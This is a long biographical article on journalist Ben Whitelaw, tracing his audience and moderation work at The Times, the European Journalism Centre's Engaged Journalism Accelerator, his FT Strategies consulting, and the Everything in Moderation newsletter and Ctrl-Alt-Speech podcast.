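# Ben Whitelaw: from newsroom audience work to Everything in Moderation

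## Journalism training and audience work at The Times

Ben Whitelaw is a British journalist and media consultant who edits Everything in Moderation, a newsletter about how online services police what their users post. He also advises publishers at FT Strategies, the Financial Times's consulting business. Before that he spent about seven years at The Times and The Sunday Times in London, where he finished as head of audience development, the newsroom work of finding readers, bringing them back and turning them into subscribers.

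Part of that job was content moderation, which means deciding which user posts to keep, remove or show to fewer people, and enforcing those decisions. Whitelaw came to the subject through newspapers, where the posts are mostly readers' comments under articles. Platforms, which are online services such as Facebook, YouTube and X that carry users' posts, have to moderate on a far larger scale. A profession called trust and safety has grown up around the task. Its members work mostly inside technology companies, where they write and enforce rules against abuse of the service.

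### Training and first jobs

Whitelaw studied English literature at the University of Birmingham from 2007 to 2010 and then spent a year at City University in London, according to an FT Strategies staff profile. At City, he took a master's in newspaper journalism. In *The (Content Moderation) Eras Tour*, a March 2026 episode of Ctrl-Alt-Speech, the podcast he co-hosts, he called the degree a stupid idea given the state of newspapers in 2010.

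Wannabe Hacks, a blog about trying to get into journalism, did more to shape what he did next. He founded it in 2010 with four other Birmingham graduates. In *Advice from a Wannabe Hack*, Petrie (2010) traced the idea to the group's time on Redbrick, the university's student paper, and to a lack of useful careers advice. Each founder took a different route into journalism and wrote under an alias. Nick Petrie was the Intern, Whitelaw the Student, and the other three the Freelancer, the Chancer and the Detective, who was on an investigative journalism course. In *Wannabe a journalist?*, an article in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Whitelaw complained that the usual advice came from people who already had jobs and had found them in a different era. They recommended taking the standard training certificate, working on a local paper and then a regional one, and hoping for a call from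 a national.

The founders spent weeks planning how often to post and what the site should look like. Whitelaw sent planning documents to Martin Belam of The Guardian, who told him to start the next day with a free WordPress template. The first version took about an hour to build. Belam's notes in *Wannabe Hacks* (2012) cover Whitelaw and Petrie's later explanation of how the site had grown. They had tweeted articles at prominent people they thought would like them and asked readers for guest posts, which filled the site and gave the contributors a reason to come back. Whitelaw's post about failing to get onto the Telegraph's graduate scheme was painful to write, but it showed readers that others were failing too.

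By April 2012, all five founders had new kinds of digital jobs in journalism. Whitelaw told the same audience that he had wanted to be a sports reporter until the site changed his mind.

Whitelaw's first job was at The Guardian. In *Wannabe Hacks scoop Kingston journalism enterprise award*, Dijck (2011) described him that June as a content coordinator there. He and Petrie had just won £1,000 from Kingston University for a proposed company, Visualist, that would teach data journalism to smaller newsrooms. At The Guardian he wrote for the Professional Networks, the paper's sections for people in particular lines of work. He covered health, social care and the public sector's use of technology and social media.

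### Roles at The Times

Whitelaw had moved to The Times by the 2012 Online Media Awards, when the cycling news site road.cc called him the paper's social media editor. *Ben Whitelaw*, a speaker page from the international publishers' association WAN-IFRA, gives him two later titles, Head of Audience Development in the heading and Head of Community and Digital Development in the text, probably because someone updated only half the page. He still held the audience title on 13 April 2018, when *EJC launches €1.7m Accelerator with support from News Integrity Initiative & Civil* (Thomas, 2018) announced his next job, at the European Journalism Centre.

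Accounts also differ on how long he stayed. The guest biography in Community Signal's *The Role of Credibility in Community Management*, an early 2019 podcast interview, gives seven years, while Whitelaw himself says eight in FT Strategies' *What 8 years in a legacy newsroom taught me about change*. Seven fits the dates better, since he was at The Guardian in late June 2011 and Geels (2018), in *Reflecting on seven months of accelerating engaged journalism*, reports that the whole team for his new job was in place by early June 2018. Eight is correct only if it counts every calendar year in which he worked there, including partial years.

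The Times and The Sunday Times had put their journalism behind a paywall in 2010, so a link on Twitter took most people to a page asking them to subscribe. Bernstein (2013), in *The Times, paywalls and social media*, quoted Whitelaw as saying that people then tended to read a rewritten version of the story on another site. Whitelaw's colleagues built a tool called "The retweeter", which showed staff journalists which stories to share with their followers and made sharing easier. Whitelaw's example of its success was a Sunday Times front-page story on lobbying, which 30 people retweeted, most of them staff. Joshua Benton of the Nieman Journalism Lab found 30 retweets underwhelming for a national paper's lead story. Bernstein added that a bare retweet carries less weight than one with a comment, and that the link still had to lead somewhere other than a sign-up page.

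Whitelaw was also one of the newsroom's contacts for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. When Twitter was introducing verification, which marked an account as genuine, it asked The Times which journalists to verify, and Whitelaw supplied a list. He recalled on Ctrl-Alt-Speech that the accounts apparently had to use a Times email address, so people across the newsroom changed the addresses on theirs. Some who had never used Twitter opened accounts because they wanted the status. Others asked him why anyone who wrote for one of the country's foremost newspapers should bother with Twitter.

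It was easier to involve the public in the cycling campaign, partly because The Times kept most of it outside the paywall. In November 2011, a lorry hit and gravely injured one of the paper's reporters as she cycled to work. The Times launched Cities fit for Cycling the following February with an eight-point manifesto. Readers could use an interactive map to mark the junctions and roads where they felt least safe, and a form to petition their MP. By the time of the awards, road.cc reported, more than 35,000 people had pledged support and readers had contributed over 7,000 stories. More than 80 MPs had attended a debate in Parliament, and a Commons committee had opened an inquiry into cycle safety. The campaign won the award for crowdsourcing and citizen journalism. Community Signal lists it among the campaigns Whitelaw ran, though a national newspaper campaign of this kind was clearly the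 work of many people.

### Newsletters and the subscription business

By the later years the audience team produced newsletters, ran the social media accounts, worked on the papers' search visibility and measured how stories performed. Since distribution depended on what editors had commissioned, Whitelaw's team began to work earlier in the process. It gave section editors figures on which stories brought in traffic, registrations or subscriptions. It also started asking whether the news conference times and the sub-editing rota still made sense for a business whose growth came from digital subscriptions. Whitelaw remembers this work as slow, and says some projects stalled and some never won over the newsroom.

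The Times used newsletters to turn registered readers into subscribers. From August 2016 it let people read a couple of articles free if they gave a name and an email address, and the allowance settled at two a week. "Different newsletters do different jobs," Whitelaw said in Digiday's *How The Times of London uses email newsletters to drive subscriptions*. Best of Times, a daily email for people who had registered but did not pay, went to about 2 million addresses by his count. It and four others, on subjects such as football and food, were meant to get readers to open enough articles to use up their allowance and see the offer to subscribe.

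Around 20 more newsletters went to paying subscribers. These weren't meant to sell anything, so they carried more original writing, and it did not matter if readers never clicked through to the site. They were meant to remind subscribers who had become less engaged what they were paying for. Red Box, a politics email launched in 2014, had 43,000 subscribers. Whitelaw admitted the system was still crude because the team had not worked out every route from newsletter to subscription and did not yet tailor content to individual readers.

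It is hard to say how much any of this added to sales. Community Signal's biography credits Whitelaw with helping both newsrooms reach 500,000 subscribers before he left in 2018. The number is reliable, since News UK, the papers' publisher, announced it. But InPublishing's *The Times & The Sunday Times reach 500,000 subscribers* dates the milestone to the end of June 2018, a few weeks after he had started his next job. The total also includes print subscribers, and 255,000 people had digital-only subscriptions.

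In Digiday's *The road to growth*, the papers' managing director, Chris Duncan, attributed the growth mainly to registration, which had signed up 3.75 million people, and to emails timed by predictive models. That May the company had also cut its subscription packages from 15 to three. The daily newsletter was also part of this explanation, and by then The Times was choosing half its contents based on each reader's history. So both newsrooms and the commercial staff contributed to the growth, and nobody has published a figure for how much of it came from the audience team.

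### Facebook groups as experiments

In the spring of 2017 the team started a Facebook group about Brexit, Britain's departure from the European Union. They named it 52|48, after the split between Leave and Remain in the referendum the previous June. Whitelaw said in Digiday's *The Times of London is wooing subscribers via a Brexit Facebook group* that the aim was to bring reporters closer to the readers the paper hoped to sign up eventually. Five social media journalists took turns to post and moderate. Members had to post original content, back up claims with evidence and stay civil. The group's description discouraged the terms "fake news" and "remoaner", an insult for people who had voted Remain.

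The Brexit group had 150 members in April and more than 1,300 by the autumn. By then, according to Digiday's *How The Times of London is using Facebook groups to drive subscriptions*, the team had added First Edition, for book lovers, with over 1,200 members, and Screen Times, for film fans, with 400. The Times said that 89% of the Brexit group's members posted, liked or commented in a given month. Moderators issued only four reminders about the rules in six months. Whitelaw attributed this to the admission process, in which staff approved every member and sometimes asked applicants questions about the topic first. People were also more open about their identities on Facebook than in comments under articles, where they seldom used their real names.

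Both Digiday headlines link the groups to gaining subscribers, but neither article reports how many were gained. Facebook told publishers little about group members, and The Times had not yet done much research into which of them already subscribed. The groups did show, cheaply and within weeks, that people who disagreed about Brexit would talk to each other if someone chose the members and monitored the conversation. Whitelaw came to see this kind of quick test as the proper use of the groups. In the 2019 Community Signal interview, he advised news organisations to use Facebook to test ideas but to avoid it for anything long-term.

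### The Brexit comment threads

In the months after the EU referendum, Whitelaw's team found that the most-read and most-commented stories were all about Brexit. A columnist writing on the subject could draw 1,200 comments, which Whitelaw remembered as running to perhaps 200 or 300 words each. Some were very good. Lawyers, people who worked in policy and civil servants, often anonymous, examined the details of leaving the EU. But the commenting software produced long threads in which no real debate could form, and readers complained that their comments sank from view as soon as newer articles appeared.

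On some days the number of comments was 25 to 30% higher than before the Brexit vote. Whitelaw found it hard to persuade managing editors to add moderators while the business value of comments was unproven, so the same staff did more work. Brexit may not account for the whole increase. At the end of 2016 The Times had switched from checking comments before publication to checking them afterwards, and Digiday reported that this alone brought in more comments because readers no longer had to wait for theirs to appear. The change freed staff for projects such as 52|48, but it also left abusive comments visible until a moderator reviewed them.

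Whitelaw's moderators had to deal with hostility between readers as well as the volume of comments. They came to know the most committed people on each side, some of whom went to extreme lengths to pursue particular opponents through the threads. In 2017 Whitelaw told Digiday that The Times had a pretty well-behaved set of readers. Two years later, when he no longer had the job, he said the discussion had sometimes descended into anger and that keeping up with it had been really difficult.

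As one response, the team invited some of the better commenters to the newsroom to meet politics journalists. It also invited the heaviest users, who might leave 20 to 25 comments in a day, so that they would get a sense of what the paper was about and perhaps behave better online. The visits cost almost nothing and treated the commenters as people worth knowing. Whitelaw's impression was that they had begun to work by the time he left, but he gave no figures for how anyone's comments changed afterwards.

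He judged the paper, and the established press in general, more harshly. He told Community Signal that the newsroom had failed to see the reaction coming. He also said that the older British media had not given enough room to people outside London who wanted to leave the EU, and that those views had been playing out in the comment threads all along. The first point is easy to accept, but the second needs some care because the surge he described came after the vote, too late to serve as a warning. By his own account, the commenters were also educated and many were professionals, so they can hardly have been typical of Leave voters across the country. Editors could have used the threads to gauge how strongly some of their readers felt, but not to judge national opinion.

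By then, Whitelaw had moderated comments for years as one of his many duties. Around the time he left for the European Journalism Centre, he began writing the weekly newsletter on moderation that became Everything in Moderation.

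## Engaged journalism and advice to publishers after 2018

Whitelaw joined the European Journalism Centre (EJC), which offers journalists grants, fellowships and events, in early summer 2018. He became engagement lead of its Engaged Journalism Accelerator, which gave small news organisations money and coaching. The EJC's *We're all in on engaged journalism now we need your help* defined engaged journalism as journalism that puts "engagement with a clearly defined community" at the centre of its ownership, reporting, distribution, impact and revenue. The community might be the people of one town, or people anywhere who care about one subject.

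Audience development, Whitelaw's job at The Times, brings readers to the news, while engaged journalism involves people in making it. They suggest subjects, supply expertise, help with the reporting and, at a cooperative, own a share of the business. The two approaches can overlap, as when The Times invited its better commenters in to meet politics journalists. In *Kathryn Geels*, notes on a talk by the accelerator's director, Tinworth (2019) recorded that its staff had replaced "audience" and "readers" with "communities" and "users" because the old terms imply a one-way broadcast. They also preferred "resilience" to "sustainability", since a news organisation has to adapt as well as survive.

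### The Engaged Journalism Accelerator

Adam Thomas, the EJC's director, designed the programme with Lucia Adams, a consultant who had helped Whitelaw's former paper, The Times, introduce its paywall. Adams interviewed 35 people from pioneering news organisations in 13 countries. Thomas (2018), in *Notes from designing a journalism accelerator*, described how the two then used Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread to decide whom to fund. They chose "early adopters", outlets that already had a loyal community but only early signs of a reliable income. Better-established outlets such as De Correspondent in the Netherlands could serve as examples, and older newspapers could learn from the events and guides.

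The accelerator launched on 13 April 2018 with a budget of €1.7 million, including €600,000 for grants. Its outside funders were the News Integrity Initiative, a philanthropic fund at the City University of New York's journalism school, and Civil, a company building a blockchain-based marketplace for journalism. Newmark J-School's *New Project to Support Community-Powered Newsrooms Across Europe* puts the initiative's contribution at $1.5 million over two years, or about €1.2 million at the exchange rate of the time. According to Journalism.co.uk's *Engaged Journalism Accelerator launches with €600,000 grant programme*, Civil put up half the grant money and the EJC matched it. If the EJC's half came out of the initiative's grant, the two funders gave about €1.5 million between them, and the launch announcements don't explain where the other €200,000 or so came from.

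Other totals are easier to reconcile. Community Signal gave the budget as $1.7 million, probably the right number in the wrong currency, and Tinworth's €2 million looks rounded.

Whitelaw worked in a team of three with the director, Kathryn Geels, and the project manager, Madalina Ciobanu. He looked after the organisations that received grants, coached them by phone and email, and ran the programme's publications. According to Journalism.co.uk's *Engaged Journalism Accelerator funds eight more community journalism projects*, he was also central to choosing most of them. The team picked the first four organisations in September 2018 through a closed call. An open call then drew 128 applications from 30 countries for the other eight places.

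In *This is why we're funding these eight news organisations doing engaged journalism*, Whitelaw (2019) explained how the team chose grantees. It considered whether applicants could name what held them back, whether they had time to take part, and whether they saw the people they served as involved communities or passive audiences. It also wanted projects that could teach the other grantees something, so it turned down around ten applicants who wanted money, usually for consultants, to write an engagement strategy. The final twelve grantees came from nine countries, and Nieman Lab (2019) published the plans of the eight from the open call.

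| Organisation | Country | Main work under the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Solomon | Greece | Training people in Athens in writing and multimedia journalism |
| Maldita.es | Spain | A system for handling hundreds of daily tip-offs from members |
| Tvoe Misto | Ukraine | Research into what its community valued in its journalism |
| Bureau Local | UK | Business development |
| Médor | Belgium | Month-long stays outside Brussels to plan investigations with residents |
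| Koncentrat | Denmark | A network of young correspondents looking for solutions to social problems |
| Krautreporter | Germany | Experiments on how readers become committed members |
| Mérce | Hungary | A system for readers to suggest stories, volunteer and raise funds |
| Decât o Revistă | Romania | A members' area for conversations with reporters |
| Civio | Spain | An online hub where readers could contribute expertise |
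| Clydesider | UK | Pop-up newsrooms and media training in West Dunbartonshire |
| On Our Radar | UK | A toolkit to teach mainstream media its methods |

Geels (2020) reported in *Notes from delivering a journalism accelerator* that each grant was between €45,800 and €50,800, including €3,800 for travel and a community meet-up. An earlier progress report by Geels listed €53,800 for Bureau Local. Twelve grants of about this size fit the €600,000 budget.

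Grantees could also call on 13 mentors and attend a bootcamp and masterclasses. The team originally planned ten events across Europe. By December 2018 it had cut the number to five because three people could not run ten in 18 months, but it eventually ran six, with 550 participants. Six "ambassadors" at other news organisations each received €5,000 to try an experiment at work and hold two meet-ups in their own countries.

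### Research with European journalists

Before awarding any grants, the team spent the summer of 2018 asking journalists what they needed. It conducted 25 phone interviews, visited 11 news organisations in five countries and ran one online survey, which together covered more than 15 countries. Whitelaw reported the results in *Why European journalists struggle to engage with their communities* (2018).

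Interviewees talked mostly about money, including pricing, marketing and how to gain members. One expert thought newsrooms should briefly forget that journalism was a public good and "think of it like selling tires". Some of the smallest outlets worried that work stopped if someone had to go to the doctor. Interviewees also wanted hard evidence that engaged journalism worked, but Whitelaw found little European data on whether organisations that practised it lasted longer. Few publishers had the time or skill to look beyond page views and connect their users' behaviour to revenue.

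Newsroom culture was another obstacle. A Swedish interviewee said colleagues who objected to experiments were reluctant to try something new. Their objection was seldom about money, which would have been easier to answer. A senior editor in Norway said most organisations had little practice in planning a project before launch or working out afterwards what had gone wrong. Several of the more inventive publications came from people who had started out in other fields, such as public relations, video or activism.

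The last two findings were about outside help. Over half the survey respondents lacked time for existing guides, and they ranked case studies and practical tips above funding opportunities. Interviewees also wanted to meet people in other countries with the same problems, preferably at small workshops.

The team built the programme's newsletter, guides and events around these answers, but they are weaker evidence about European journalists in general. Whitelaw did not report how many people had answered the survey. The EJC's invitation had also asked for journalists who already practised engaged journalism or wanted to do more of it, so editors who thought the idea a waste of time had little reason to reply.

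That December the team brought 30 practitioners to Madrid for two days to discuss what journalism would look like if it came from within communities. Ciobanu, Geels and Whitelaw turned the discussions into a report, which the European Journalism Centre's *What would journalism look like if it was generated from within communities* presents as a guide for people who already work this way. Schmidt (2019) summarised its five recommendations for Nieman Lab:

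- Make a change of culture inside the organisation a priority, so that engagement is everyone's responsibility.
- Meet people face to face, because online tools are not enough by themselves.
- Use simpler language and show people how the journalism gets made.
- Stay in a community instead of "parachuting" in for one story, and check that the organisation and the community want the same results.
- Research the connection between trust and revenue.

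The work of Civio, the Spanish grantee, illustrates the method better than the recommendations do. In June 2018 it reported on households that qualified for an electricity subsidy but had not claimed it and might soon lose the chance. Civio helped build a web application that asked people a few short questions and told them whether they were eligible, and it took its findings to government representatives. In October the government announced that people who moved to the new system by the end of the year could receive the subsidy retroactively. The case shows that involving people can make journalism more useful to them, but not that they will pay for it, which is why the fifth recommendation was necessary.

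### Engagement and income

The accelerator had been more confident at the start. In his design notes of April 2018, under the heading "Engagement is sustainability", Thomas wrote that Adams's interviews had made the link between revenue and community engagement clear. But Adams had interviewed pioneers, and Thomas himself called their examples isolated and at an early stage. The sample would not have included outlets that had tried the same thing and closed.

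In early 2019 Whitelaw told Community Signal that nobody had really proved that a more engaged audience would bring financial sustainability, though he called it "one of our best shots". He thought the accelerator could help by producing case studies, but that nobody could properly argue for this route until those had been evaluated.

In March 2020 Geels published interim findings from an evaluation of the programme, which the EJC had commissioned from a firm called MTM. All 12 grantees said the programme had taught them more about their communities, increased participation and widened their reach. The financial results were much weaker. Each organisation rated itself on a scale from viable through sustainable to resilient when it applied and again at the end. Four reported progress, seven no change and one a decline.

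Every grantee reported higher engagement, but finances improved at only a third of the organisations. These results give Thomas's heading little support, but they don't disprove it, because each group of grantees had only about nine months, and almost 60% said this was too short even to complete their funded project. The number of organisations exploring memberships or subscriptions doubled to ten, and some of those schemes may have made money later.

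The four successes are also hard to credit to engagement alone. Each organisation had received about €50,000 and free advice, and the team had chosen them partly for their prospects. The interim findings include no comparison with similar outlets outside the programme. Five grantees said the programme had helped them secure further investment, but money from investors or foundations is different from money from a community. The grantees were reporting to their funder and had some reason to be positive, so their seven answers of "no change" are more believable than their unanimous answers about engagement.

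By 2019 Whitelaw's advice had moved some way from the opening slogan. In *Five essential ingredients to make your community-driven journalism more resilient*, Whitelaw (2019) placed reader revenue last, after leadership, collaboration among staff, ways for people to take part, and attention to what users need. An organisation with the first four in place could start asking for money, but he warned against doing so too quickly. In one of his examples, the Dublin Inquirer asked its members what to put to candidates in the 2019 local elections. More than 200 members suggested topics, 11 volunteered to press the candidates for answers, and over 100 candidates responded. Whitelaw reported a spike in subscriptions but gave no figure, and the election alone could have raised interest in the paper.

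American funders had the same difficulty with evidence. The Lenfest Institute's *Learning to Listen* (2019) looked at newsrooms that had adopted two engagement services, Hearken and GroundSource. Many had tiny budgets and kept their data in incompatible systems. The study advised funders who wanted more rigorous evidence on revenue to consider paying for the data collection themselves.

The accelerator ended in December 2019, months before the pandemic disrupted publishers' finances. Merryfield (2021), in *Engaged journalism in Central and Eastern Europe*, reported that some outlets the EJC interviewed lost up to 90% of their income early in the first lockdowns, most often because they depended on advertising. The Hungarian site G7.hu's appeal for reader donations did better than the site had expected but covered only 6% of its expenses. The EJC used Whitelaw's five ingredients to design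 an emergency fund for 14 news organisations.

### Consulting and FT Strategies

After the accelerator, Whitelaw worked as an independent consultant on newsroom and content strategy. According to a later speaker profile on the Agor app, his clients were news media across Africa, the Middle East and Europe, though it names none. He then joined FT Strategies as a senior consultant and later became a manager. He appears to still work there, as the FT Strategies staff page listed him in May 2026 as helping publishers with digital growth plans and changes to newsroom culture. He wrote his moderation newsletter alongside all these jobs.

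One early project at FT Strategies was the Audience Diversity Academy, run with the Google News Initiative, Google's programme for publishers. Whitelaw helped six publishers from Europe, the Middle East and Africa reach groups who seldom read them. In *Introducing the Audience Diversity Framework*, he reported that a climate newsletter had a higher share of women among its subscribers than the rest of its portfolio, and added that the experiments needed further validation. The argument for the work was partly commercial, since FT Strategies believed publishers needed a wider range of readers to become financially sustainable.

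Whitelaw's FT Strategies article on what eight years at The Times taught him about change sets out four steps for a newsroom that still works to the habits of print. He advises managers to begin by finding curious, digitally fluent colleagues, often new hires, along with some experienced, respected ones. These people need a clear mandate and a warning to expect resistance. They also need data on who the readers are and which articles did well. Whitelaw cautions that editors may use figures to justify a decision they have already made, so someone should point out, for instance, that a successful story spent the busiest part of the day on the homepage.

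The next step is to experiment with what the newsroom commissions. A sceptical section editor might learn that first-person features about health do little for unregistered visitors but turn registered readers into subscribers at a higher rate. Whitelaw also suggests limited-run newsletters and podcasts, which the newsroom should close if they miss an agreed audience target. The last step is to train everyone, including sub-editors and graphics staff, through job swaps, lunchtime sessions and junior colleagues who teach senior ones. When an attempt fails, the team looks for new people willing to experiment and repeats the steps.

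The agreed target is probably the most useful part, because a newsroom has to decide in advance what would count as failure. The rest is harder to judge. Whitelaw says his team arrived at the four steps almost without realising it, so he is describing a pattern he saw afterwards, at one large, famous newspaper. He likes to think the team's successes helped the company's financial turnaround, but he offers no figures. Small outlets like those the accelerator funded would also struggle to find a spare data analyst.

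This is a return to audience development, in which readers influence the newsroom through data about what they read and buy, rather than by helping with the reporting. Whitelaw still believed, as he had at the accelerator and perhaps earlier at The Times, that a newsroom's own habits are the main obstacle. He tells publishers to win over senior editors and also the managing editors and desk managers, who may never write a story but know everyone and spend their days in the newsroom.

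## Everything in Moderation and the Ctrl-Alt-Speech podcast

For years Everything in Moderation was a weekly email from one person. By the end of 2026 it was a small publication with three newsletters and a podcast. Much of the podcast's money had come from the field it covers.

### Why a newsletter on moderation

Whitelaw gave his reasons to Community Signal in early 2019. Over the previous year or so, he had seen moderation, the unglamorous work he had done at The Times, become one of the most debated subjects on the internet. Platforms sold advertising around users' posts, so rules about those posts could affect their whole business, and regulation was approaching in the United States and Europe.

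Whitelaw wanted to know who should write the rules. He pictured the companies' guidelines coming from a policy team in a San Francisco office, probably not a very diverse one. Governments could instead set rules for one country or agree on them across several. He said he kept changing his mind and was undecided for the moment. His newsletter rounded up the week's best articles and added some of his thoughts, so it was partly a way for him to follow the debate.

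The first issue went out in about 2018, but the exact date is uncertain and can't be worked out from the issue numbers. Number 215 went out on 8 September 2023, and counting back a week at a time puts number 1 in early August 2019, months after Whitelaw had discussed the newsletter on Community Signal. He must have skipped weeks or started numbering late.

His sense of who needed this kind of coverage seems to have come later. In an August 2025 episode of Ctrl-Alt-Speech, he recalled talking to people in trust and safety for a freelance project in about 2020 or 2021. He had found moderation hard enough at a single newspaper and guessed that people at large technology companies were struggling too. He found that they felt isolated and had trouble winning support for their ideas inside the company when safety conflicted with growth or the share price. Whitelaw gave this as his reason for starting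 the podcast, but by 2023 the newsletter was clearly for the same people.

### An edition from September 2023

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has released documents that include issue 215 of Whitelaw's *Everything in Moderation*, titled *UK safety bill "not technically feasible", ActiveFence acquires rival and familiar faces*. The issue has six sections.

| Section | Main items | Whitelaw's own comment |
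|---|---|---|
| Policies | A British minister's apparent admission that the technology to scan encrypted messages did not yet exist | Both sides had grounds to claim victory |
| Products | The purchase of Spectrum Labs by ActiveFence, a rival seller of moderation tools | More small companies might find buyers within 12 to 18 months |
| Platforms | Allegations about the handling of sexual assaults at Sama, formerly Meta's moderation contractor in Kenya; new rules at the dating app Bumble | He hoped Sama now took better care of its workers |
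| People | Richard Mathenge, who helped form a union of African moderators, on Time magazine's list of influential people in AI | He was delighted to see Mathenge included |
| Posts of note | Three social media posts, on hate speech and on X's Community Notes | Elon Musk had spoiled a feature that could have been good |
| Job of the week | A policy job at OpenAI in the UK | The advertisement gave no salary |

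At the foot of the email, Whitelaw describes his work as reading and summarising what others have published, and he did no original reporting for this edition. For the lead item he took the minister's comments from the Financial Times and noted that secure messaging services had threatened, a few weeks earlier, to leave the UK if the Online Safety Bill passed. He wrote that privacy advocates thought they had won, while others doubted that the comments meant much or would change the final law. He linked to a comparison of the government's statements in July and September. Whitelaw, a former comment moderator, finished with a joke about ministers opening and scanning everyone's letters, taken from a reader's comment on the Financial Times site.

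He usually gives his opinion in a sentence at the end of an item. He is careful with other people's claims, and attributes to a press release the claim that the ActiveFence deal was the largest in the industry. His interests are clearer from the stories he chooses. Workers in Kenya appear in two of the four main sections, and the twelve bare links beneath the main items cover topics from Australian disinformation policy to DoorDash's alcohol deliveries. This range was probably what made the newsletter most useful to a reader who worked on one product at one company.

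### Readers, members and new editions

The newsletter had more than 1,900 subscribers in September 2023, according to the same edition. Whitelaw welcomed new ones from Spotify, the Mozilla Foundation, the law firm Linklaters and DCMS, a British government department. Membership cost less than $2 a week, and members could advertise a job for free. He told readers that without members the newsletter "would have folded by now", but he didn't say how many there were. If one subscriber in ten had paid, the income would have been under $20,000 a year, which would explain why he kept other work.

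An undated biography of Whitelaw on Buzzsprout, the podcast's hosting service, puts the readership at over 2,200. The page is old, since it mentions only one weekly newsletter, refers to X as Twitter, and describes Alice Hunsberger, who now writes for the publication, as an executive at the dating app Grindr. The figure probably dates from around the winter of 2023–24, because it is higher than the one from September 2023 and the podcast began in March 2024. It does not indicate the readership in 2026.

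In that biography, Hunsberger recommends the newsletter as "an essential read". She later became its second writer, with her own weekly edition, T&S Insider, and Whitelaw's round-up became Week in Review. IQPC's *Everything in Moderation*, a profile on a conference organiser's site, lists the two side by side. According to Ghost, a publishing service the newsletter used, Hunsberger has led policy and operations teams at OkCupid and Grindr and now works at Musubi, an AI moderation company. Unlike Whitelaw, she had done this work inside platforms.

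A third newsletter, Owen Bennett's The Regulatory Brief, followed at the end of November 2026 and comes out every two weeks. *Owen Bennett on online safety enforcement in 2026 and what comes next* (Whitelaw, 2026) introduced Bennett through an interview. By then the site also had guides, a series of interviews and a page for sponsors. It had started on a service called Revue, then moved to Ghost and later to beehiiv.

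### Ctrl-Alt-Speech

Hunsberger also introduced Whitelaw to Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, an American technology blog that is nearly 30 years old. They met over drinks in 2023 at TrustCon, the largest conference for trust and safety staff, and found they had both been thinking of a weekly news podcast about online speech. Masnick announced the podcast on 7 March 2024 in Techdirt's *Announcing Ctrl-Alt-Speech*.

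Masnick hoped the podcast would persuade the general public that most moderation decisions are hard choices between bad options, and that a bad result doesn't prove somebody wicked or stupid was in charge. Whitelaw had in mind the isolated professionals he had interviewed. The two hosts have tried to choose stories that serve both groups.

In the original format, the hosts discussed one or two big stories at length and then several smaller ones, in a little under an hour. They collected possible stories in a shared spreadsheet during the week and recorded on Thursday evening, British time, and their producer usually published the edited episode by midnight. Whitelaw tries to include something from outside the United States and Europe, though he concedes this isn't always possible. In Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *Celebrating 100 Episodes & Launching Our Patreon*, from April 2026, he estimated that planning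 and recording took three to four hours a week, before any editing.

Part of that time went into choosing titles, which are nearly always puns. In 2025 Masnick built an AI tool that read each transcript and suggested titles in the style of the earlier ones. He estimated at least 30% of the titles since then had come from it. Whitelaw had just called the tool terrible at titles, and had thought Masnick came up with those himself.

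When one host is away, a guest fills in. Dave Willner, who had worked in trust and safety at Facebook, Airbnb and OpenAI, joined Masnick for an episode that Techdirt's *Ctrl-Alt-Speech* (2025) announced that October. Casey Newton, the founder of the technology newsletter Platformer, joined Whitelaw in 2026, in an episode listed in Techdirt's *Ctrl-Alt-Speech* pages. In November 2026, Dex Hunter-Torricke, who used to run communications at Google DeepMind and had also worked for Facebook and SpaceX, joined Whitelaw on Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *When The Chips Are Down*. Guests like these can explain how the companies in the news make decisions, though several used to work for those companies, in Hunter-Torricke's case in public relations.

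By August 2025 the podcast had been downloaded almost 700,000 times in 18 months. If episodes came out at a steady rate up to the hundredth the following April, that is very roughly 10,000 downloads an episode. Downloads overstate listeners, since apps fetch episodes that nobody plays, but the figure is still far larger than the newsletter's last known subscriber count.

The podcast's subject has widened since the launch. Masnick said in April 2026 that AI had since taken over much of the internet, and that many of the old questions about platforms now applied to AI in a slightly different form. The episode with Hunter-Torricke was largely about AI safety agreements, new AI laws and the automation of AI research.

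### Conference appearances

Ctrl-Alt-Speech has recorded an episode on stage at TrustCon every year since 2024. Whitelaw missed the 2025 recording and returned in July 2026. The guests in 2026 were Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations and Zoe Darme of Google, according to Masnick in *trustcon*.

Whitelaw's earlier speaking engagements, such as the talk on Wannabe Hacks, were for journalists and publishers. In January 2025 he and Masnick were guests on Executive Platforms' *The Ctrl-Alt-Speech Podcast*, where they discussed what changes in online speech meant for business leaders. At TrustCon 2026 he took part in Safe Space's *TrustCon Roundtable*, a podcast discussion about how to tell the trust and safety profession's story more effectively, with Yoel Roth, head of trust and safety at the dating company Match Group, and Vaishnavi J, who runs a child safety advisory firm.

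### Paying for the podcast

The podcast launched with a grant from the Future of Online Trust & Safety Fund, which pools money from several donors to strengthen the profession. The hosts also sold sponsorship, at first to one company per episode. The sponsor paid for a 10- to 12-minute interview with one of the hosts, which ran after the news.

The grant covered a year and a half. In August 2025, with the money running out, Whitelaw and Masnick devoted an episode to how they might keep the podcast going. Whitelaw said that without sponsors it would be hard to set aside time for the research, since neither Techdirt nor Everything in Moderation made much money. They were looking for another funder and considering paid subscriptions, but worried about spoiling their relationship with listeners.

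Eight months later the hosts chose subscriptions but kept sponsorship, which Masnick said in the hundredth episode had not been enough to sustain the show. From 28 May 2026, people who paid through Patreon, a membership service, got a longer episode on Thursday with an extra major story, and everyone else got a shorter one a day later. A more expensive tier let members suggest stories. The hosts also dropped the weekly opening joke. Whitelaw had to find a new prompt from an app's home screen for each one, which had become a chore by about the twentieth episode.

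The show was still running in late November 2026. The free part of Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *Make America Break Again* opened with outages at banks and airlines, while the part for paying supporters covered new British rules on child sexual abuse material. Some of the stories closest to the podcast's original subject now reach only people who pay, which is a drawback for a show that set out to educate the public.

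### Independence

Nearly everyone who has paid for *Ctrl-Alt-Speech*, Masnick and Whitelaw's podcast, has a stake in its subject, although Everything in Moderation describes itself as independent. The grant came from a fund for building up trust and safety. In November 2026 the podcast's website listed ten sponsors, including the platform Discord, the technology trade association CCIA, and several companies that sell moderation software or services. Two of the sponsors, TaskUs and Concentrix, supply outsourced moderators. Whitelaw had told Community Signal in 2019 that the culture of outsourcing was one of the big problems with moderation.

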